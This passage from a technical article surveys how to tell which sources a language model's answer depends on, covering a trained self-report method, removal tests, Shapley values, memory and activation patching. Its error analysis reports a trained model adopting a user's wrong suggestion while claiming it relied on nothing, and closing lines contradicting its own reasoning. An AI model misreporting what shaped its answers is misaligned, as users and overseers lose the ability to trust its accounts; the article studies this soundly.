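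Several comparisons suggest that the removal labels caused the improvement. When Zhou and colleagues gave each training example the closing line from another example chosen at random, Qwen3-8B's balanced accuracy stayed at 0.50. Telling the untrained model to name only information that had changed its answer gave 0.51. Training the model to acknowledge the suggestion in its written reasoning raised the reasoning's balanced accuracy to 0.74, but the closing line, which is the part users read, remained at 0.50.

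Zhou and colleagues also tried reinforcement learning, rewarding the model whenever its closing line agreed with the removal test. The results stayed near chance as well. About 79% of the sampled answers did not depend on the suggestion, so a model could earn most of the reward by always writing "none". CREDIT avoids this by limiting how many such examples its training set contains. Zhou and colleagues left out parts of the reinforcement method they were adapting, so their result is only weak evidence about that method itself.

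### What the training carried over to

CREDIT also worked on retrieved passages that Zhou and colleagues had not written. On the 200 science questions, Qwen3-8B's balanced accuracy rose from 0.66 to between 0.77 and 0.84 in three training runs. The trained models still credited 86% to 92% of the influential passages, but only 21% to 38% of the non-influential ones, compared with 65% before training. The improvement came mainly from fewer unnecessary credits, which were the untrained model's most common error with passages.

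The improvement depended on training with several kinds of source. A model trained only on user suggestions credited just 15% of the influential passages, because it had learned to name either the user's suggestion or nothing. The full training also raised balanced accuracy for two kinds of source that it had not included, from 0.51 to 0.75 for tags attached to the question and from 0.68 to 0.79 for users who claimed to be experts. Balanced accuracy barely changed for notes in the system prompt, from 0.62 to 0.63.

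Ordinary retrieval makes the task harder because it gives a model many sources at once. When a prompt contained two sources with conflicting answers, CREDIT raised the balanced accuracy of Qwen3-8B from 0.64 to 0.75. When the source that mattered was another AI system's answer, both Qwen models credited it in only 8% to 9% of cases. Zhou and colleagues did not test prompts with the five or ten passages that a search system usually supplies.

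### The errors that remained

The trained Qwen3-8B made 339 errors in 2,121 reports, or about one in six, across user suggestions and five other kinds of source. In 197 cases it left out a source that had influenced its answer, and in the other 142 it credited a source that had not.

Of the 142 unnecessary credits, 139 occurred when the answer agreed with the source. For example, when asked how many houses there are in a game of Monopoly, the model agreed with the user's suggestion of 32 and added that it would not have given this answer otherwise. But it had answered 32 in all four runs without the suggestion. The model seems to have treated agreement with a source as a sign that its answer depended on that source.

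When the model failed to name a source it had used, it often presented the adopted answer as its own knowledge. One question asked which character Patrick Duffy played in *Dallas*. Without a suggestion, the model correctly answered Bobby Ewing all four times. When the user suggested J.R. Ewing, the model gave that answer and reported that it had relied on nothing. The researchers found this pattern in 32 of the 50 omissions they examined by hand. Both kinds of error were more common when the model's answers without the source varied from run to run.

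The closing line can also contradict the reasoning. In one case, the model attributed its answer to a tag attached to the question in its reasoning, then wrote "none" in the closing line. When the reasoning contained a draft of the closing line, the final version contradicted that draft in 26% of responses, up from 2% before training.

Despite these errors, the trained model's closing line carries information that isn't obvious from the question. Zhou and colleagues built a classifier that predicted influence from only the question and the suggested answer. It ranked a random influential case above a random non-influential one 78% of the time, which rose to 87% when they added the closing line. They do not claim that the model observes its own computation, and it may only have learned which of its answers tend to change.

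Rerunning the model is still more reliable than asking it. A single extra answer without the source reproduced the labels from four reruns with a balanced accuracy of about 0.97. That figure is somewhat too high because the extra answer was one of the four. The trained line is mainly useful when readers receive one response and can't rerun the model, or when reruns cost too much. The four-rerun rule requires eight extra answers for two sources and would require forty for ten passages. Even forty would not be enough if some of the passages matter only in combination.

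## When does a removal test give the wrong answer?

A removal test shows whether a claim depended on a source. Readers often want to know whether the model took the claim from that source, and a removal test can give the wrong answer to that question even when its measurement is correct.

### Two passages that state the same fact

Suppose a model gives a claim a probability of 0.95 if it receives passage A, passage B or both, and 0.10 if it receives neither. Removing either passage alone changes nothing, because the other still states the fact, so leave-one-out gives both a score of zero. Removing both lowers the probability by 0.85. In *Fair Document Valuation in LLM Summaries via Shapley Values*, Ye and Yoganarasimhan (2025) use a similar example to warn against acting on such scores. Someone who discarded both documents because each scored zero would lose everything they contributed.

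Yuan, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *One Fact, Many Places*, looked for copies of this kind in long documents with charts and tables. In one benchmark, about 20% of the questions relied on a fact that also appeared outside the place listed as evidence. For questions about financial reports, the share was 14 out of 26. An AI model did the labelling, and a check by two human reviewers suggests that the overall share is closer to a third.

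They then covered the listed evidence with a grey box (or, for the text model, a placeholder) and asked the questions again. In another run, they covered every known copy of that evidence. The input always had six pages, including one with a copy. The table gives the percentage of initially correct answers that stayed correct after masking.

| Model | Listed evidence covered | Every known copy covered | Survived only the first |
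|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 86.2 | 31.0 | 55.2 |
| InternVL3-8B | 76.9 | 30.8 | 46.2 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 93.8 | 53.1 | 40.6 |
| Qwen3-4B (text only) | 76.0 | 20.0 | 56.0 |

For the answers in the last column, covering only one location would have made the evidence there seem unnecessary, even though the answers depended on the fact stated there. Covering random lines of the same total size had a much smaller effect, between 3.7% and 10.1%. Each row includes only 25 to 32 answers, all to questions chosen because the fact was stated more than once.

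The tester can fix this by removing all the copies at once, but has to find them first. Yuan and colleagues had a model check whether other parts of the document stated the same fact. Masking the parts that the model judged to do so achieved 78% of the extra effect of masking every known copy. Masking every block of text that contained the same number or phrase worked at least as well, but it covered three times the area, because a figure such as "41%" recurs with unrelated meanings.

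Besides replacing one another, copies of a fact may add to its influence on the model. *How retriever redundancy and diversity impact RAG effectiveness* (2026) describes an experiment in which repeated paraphrases changed a model's belief more readily than the same number of varied documents. Removing all the copies then removes both the fact and the effect of repeating it.

### Shapley values

Joint removal gives one number for the whole group. To divide it among the sources, researchers often use the Shapley value, which comes from game theory. One imagines adding the sources to an empty input one at a time and records how much each raises the claim's probability. The Shapley value is the average of this increase over all possible orders:

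Shapley(s) = average over orders of [p(claim | earlier sources and s) − p(claim | earlier sources)]

In the example, whichever of A and B comes first raises the probability from 0.10 to 0.95, and the other adds nothing. Each passage therefore gets an average of (0.85 + 0) / 2 = 0.425, and the two values add up to the joint effect of 0.85.

ContextCite, which fits a linear model to random removals, also splits the credit. The two passages together raise the logit from −2.20 to 2.94. A linear model fitted equally to all four combinations gives each passage half of that increase, 2.57, before any penalty shrinks the weights. In practice, Yuan and colleagues found that when a fact had a copy, the listed evidence received about a third of the score it received when the fact appeared only once.

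An exact Shapley value requires the claim's probability for every subset of the sources, which means 1,024 subsets for ten passages and more than a billion for thirty. Testers can instead estimate the value by sampling random orders of the sources. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) explains that this estimate is unbiased and that its variance is inversely proportional to the number of orders, so halving the typical error takes four times as many orders.

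Much of the recent work on retrieved documents is about how to pay the people who wrote them. Ye and Yoganarasimhan valued Amazon reviews by how much they improved an AI-written summary. They used 48 queries with eight reviews each, so calculating exact Shapley values took 255 summaries per query. Dividing the value equally among the reviews gave errors of more than 150% on average, and dividing it according to relevance to the query gave errors of more than 30%. Their faster method groups similar reviews, calculates a value for each group and divides it equally among the members. With three groups, it needs seven summaries. Passages A and B would form one group, worth 0.85, and each would again get 0.425.

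*MaxShapley* (Patel, Zhou and Fanti, 2025) avoids rerunning the model. A second model breaks the answer into key points and scores how well each source supports each point. For each point, a set of sources gets the score of its best source, and the set's value is the weighted sum of these scores. This makes exact Shapley values easy to compute. If two sources support a point with scores of 0.9 and 0.6, they share the first 0.6 equally and the stronger one keeps the remaining 0.3, for totals of 0.6 and 0.3. On questions that require several facts, the sources the method chose overlapped closely with human labels (0.88 on a scale from 0 to 1). It used 5.4% of the tokens that the exact calculation needed. KernelSHAP, a standard approximation, needed about 15 times as many tokens as MaxShapley for similar quality.

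MaxShapley is more efficient because it divides credit by how much each source supports the answer, instead of testing how the answer changes when a source is removed. A source that merely agrees with an answer the model gave from memory can therefore get full credit. This may still be a reasonable way to pay publishers.

Even exact Shapley values based on removal leave out information about how the sources relate. In each row below, the claim's probability is 0.10 with neither passage and 0.95 with both.

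| Relation between A and B | Probability with only one | Leave-one-out score, each | Shapley value, each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either is enough | 0.95 | 0 | 0.425 |
| Each adds the same amount | 0.525 | 0.425 | 0.425 |
| Both are necessary | 0.10 | 0.85 | 0.425 |

The Shapley values are identical even though the leave-one-out scores differ. *Quantifying Model Uniqueness in Heterogeneous AI Ecosystems* (2026) proves a version of this for two identical AI models, each of which gets half the credit although the group doesn't need both. The probabilities for the subsets are therefore worth reporting along with the Shapley values.

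Copies also affect how much credit a publisher receives. If three passages state the same fact and two come from one website, each passage gets 0.283, so the website gets 0.567 for information it could have supplied once. *Context Dependence and Reliability in Autoregressive Language Models* likewise warns that repeated text can receive extra credit without adding information.

### When memory can replace the source

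A model may have learned the fact stated in a passage during training, and a tester cannot delete this parametric memory as they could a second copy of the passage. Suppose a model answers that Paris is the capital of France with or without a passage that states this. The model did not need the passage, but it may still have copied "Paris" from the passage when it was present and relied on memory only when the passage was missing.

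A removal test compares two runs with different inputs, so it can show that the model didn't need an input, but not that the model didn't use it in the original run. Zhou and colleagues make this distinction for their influence labels, which measure dependence rather than internal reliance. They count a suggestion as non-influential if it only reinforces an answer the model would have given anyway.

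*How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* tests whether attribution scores can show which passages a model has already learned. The experimenters trained models on a collection of cybersecurity texts, then gave them passages from that collection mixed with passages from another one. The best of four attribution methods, which included ContextCite, classified passages correctly 52% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The paper's explanation is that removing a passage from the input does not remove what the model learned from it in training, so a low score can mean either that the passage is irrelevant or that the model has already learned its content.

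The experiment supports that explanation, but it is a harsh test of the methods. The labels recorded which collection a passage came from, not whether the model used it, so a low score for a new passage counted as an error even if the passage played no part in the answer. After the training, scores from the three methods based on the answer's probability shifted downwards, as a measure of dependence should when a model needs the text less.

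A run with no sources shows whether the model can answer from memory, but how readily it uses its memory depends on what else is in the input. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) cites a study of six models that could answer a question correctly on their own. When an unrelated passage preceded the question, they disregarded the remembered answer in over 60% of cases. So if a tester removes the one relevant passage and leaves nine irrelevant ones, the answer may disappear even though the model could give it with no passages at all. It helps to run the test both with the irrelevant passages and with none.

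Changing the fact in the source tests whether the source can override the model's memory when the two disagree. An answer of "Tokyo" can hardly have come from memory, but it doesn't show where the original answer came from, because the source and memory agreed in the original run. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* reports that, when a passage contradicted what the models had learned in training, four of five models followed it in 94% to 99% of cases, even for the facts they were most confident about. With such models, the edited fact nearly always appears in the answer, whatever produced the original one. An implausible edit can cause the opposite error by making the model answer from memory, as large changes to dates did.

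*Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models* (2026) avoids the overlap by building examples in which the model can get the fact from either the text or its memory, but not both. These examples provide reliable labels for training a detector, but they cannot directly show what a model does when both sources are available.

### Earlier words in the answer

When Cohen-Wang and colleagues test one sentence of a longer answer, they keep the earlier sentences fixed. The model wrote those sentences with every source present, so they may still contain information from the removed source.

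Suppose a passage states that a bridge opened in 1932, and the model writes, "The bridge opened in 1932. It turned 90 in 2022." If the tester deletes the passage but keeps the model's first sentence, the second is still easy to predict. Its probability might be 0.90 with both, 0.88 without the passage, and 0.05 with neither. The removal test would report a drop of only 0.02, although the date came from the passage.

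The first sentence is now another copy of the fact. *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* therefore treats earlier parts of the output as possible causes and removes them too. But its default method removes one part at a time, so in this example either the passage or the first sentence would always remain, and both would score close to zero. A version that takes twice as much computation also removes random pairs. A tester who suspects a particular sentence can remove it together with the source.

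Another remedy is to have the model write a new answer from the beginning. None of the original answer remains, so the result includes any effect the passage had through earlier sentences. This takes more computation than scoring a fixed text.

Earlier words in a claim can also make later ones predictable without the source. After "Heath", the word "Ledger" is nearly certain with or without the article about him. Removing the article mostly lowers the probability of the first word that carries the fact, so an average over the whole sentence can hide the drop.

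### Inputs unlike the training data

Removing text can also create an input unlike anything the model saw in training. Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, imagine a model that learns to classify single words as positive or negative. If a researcher replaces a word with a blank marker that never appeared in the training data, the model's output depends largely on chance factors such as its random initial weights, and so does any importance score based on that output.

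Researchers compared five ways of removing the same randomly chosen words from the input of text classifiers. Accuracy stayed highest when they hid the words from the attention mechanism or replaced them with a mask marker. For one model on film reviews, deleting the words lowered accuracy by up to 4.7 points more than hiding them. For another model, replacing the words' internal representations with zeros lowered accuracy by up to 10.5 points more than using the marker. Since the missing words were the same, these differences came from the removal method.

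Hase and colleagues then trained classifiers on normal texts and on copies with most of their words removed. Accuracy on incomplete texts rose by as much as 22.9 points, while accuracy on normal texts fell by 0.7 points on average. On a set of yes-or-no questions, a random search for words to remove could lower confidence by an average of 55.8 points before this training and 31.6 points after it. Part of the original drop may therefore have been caused by the strange input rather than the lost information.

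The first measurement was still correct in one sense. Hase and colleagues point out that, for a given trained model, removing the words did cause the change. They object that people interpret an importance score as a measure of what the model learned to treat as evidence, when it may measure something else.

Deleting a whole passage is usually less drastic than deleting scattered words, because the result is still ordinary text. But it can leave a gap in the numbering, or an instruction to answer only from the passages when none remain. It also changes the position of the text that follows. *Context or Knowledge* (Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues, 2026) avoided this shift by using alternative documents with the same number of tokens. A tester can also swap a passage for unrelated text of equal length. The replacement may have effects of its own, as the unrelated passages that suppressed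 memory did, so trying several is safer.

In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model to reconstruct texts in which random tokens were masked, so masked inputs resemble its training data. They argue that replacing text with something unlike the training data shows how a model extrapolates, not what role the missing text played. Their approach makes removal tests more meaningful for their own model, but an existing model would need further training to benefit from it.

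### Chance differences between answers

Suppose a model makes a claim in 90% of its sampled answers no matter which passages it has. A tester removes each of ten passages in turn and generates one new answer each time. The chance that the claim is missing from at least one answer is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65%, and the tester would then wrongly blame the passage removed for that answer. If the tester generates four answers per removed passage and counts an effect only when the claim appears in at most one of them, the chance of wrongly blaming at least one of the ten passages falls to about 4%.

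The calculation assumes that the tester can recognise the claim when it reappears. If the tester counts every rewording as a change, almost any passage will look influential, which is one problem with the ProvenAI example. If the tester matches claims too loosely, different claims will count as the same and real effects will be missed. Scoring answers only as right or wrong doesn't eliminate chance differences either. When Yuan and colleagues gave GPT-6.1 Sol the same inputs twice, 3% of its answers to control questions changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right.

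### Does looking inside the network help?

If a model would give the same output whether it used passage A, passage B or memory, evidence from inside the network might show which one it used. Afendulev and colleagues found that models carry information about sources that the text of an answer does not reveal. They gave four models, with 7 to 32 billion parameters, a one-sentence document and a simple factual question. After each model answered, they asked it whether the answer had come from the document or from its own knowledge. A model might answer "Paris" in two runs but name the document in one and its own knowledge in the other, depending on whether the document was relevant.

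While a model writes, software stores the internal numbers computed at each earlier position for later positions to use. Deleting the document's stored numbers after the model had answered never changed its report about the answer's source. Copying in the numbers stored for the question and answer in another run, where both had exactly the same words, always changed the report. The researchers had kept only runs in which the model initially gave the expected answer and report, so these rates do not measure how accurate such reports are in general.

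The result also means that a removal test has not fully removed a document if it deletes the document's stored numbers but keeps those for later text. Full removal requires the model to process the later text again without the document.

This stored information may reflect use of the document, or only that a relevant document was available. Afendulev and colleagues say that their experiments cannot separate the two. But when they shifted the stored numbers in the same direction while the model was answering, between 51% and 85% of answers switched from the document's version of a fact to the remembered one, or the reverse. This shows that the information can influence which source an answer comes from, but not that it records which source the model used for a particular answer.

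Activation patching, which copies internal numbers from one run of the model into another, has several of the same weaknesses as removing text. Its result depends on the input chosen for the second run. If that input contains an irrelevant document, an effect may show only that some part of the network detects relevant text. Patching can also combine numbers that the network would never produce together, which is another kind of unfamiliar input.

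The effects of removing components one at a time also need not sum to the effect of removing them together. Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Matryoshka Attribution*, note that testing each component takes one run, but a complete account of n components would take 2ⁿ runs. Attention heads that do the same work can hide each other's effects, as passages A and B did. Arora and colleagues reduce the computation by learning an order in which to keep components that preserves the model's behaviour. This can find a small set of components that is enough to produce the behaviour, but another set might also have been enough.

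Measurements of an unaltered run, such as how much each position contributes to an attention head's output, have the advantage of describing the run that produced the answer. They could therefore show that one of two identical passages contributed more than the other. But they cover only some steps of the computation, and researchers still have to decide how large a contribution counts as use.

### Which test suits which claim

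The best first test is to run the model without any sources. If it still makes the claim, it can do so from memory, and an unchanged answer in later tests will not show that it ignored the sources. Which tests to run next depends on what the tester wants to show.

| Claim | Suitable test |
|---|---|
| The answer needed this passage, given the others | Remove the passage and generate several new answers |
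| The answer needed this fact from the input | Remove every passage that states the fact |
| This passage is enough for the answer | Keep only this passage and compare with the run that has no sources |
| These passages share responsibility for the answer | Calculate Shapley values and report the probability for each subset |
| The passage can override the model's memory | Change the fact wherever it appears |
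| The passage affected a later sentence, directly or through earlier ones | Generate the answer again from the beginning |
| The model read this passage and not an identical one | No removal test can show this; measurements inside the unaltered run may give partial evidence |
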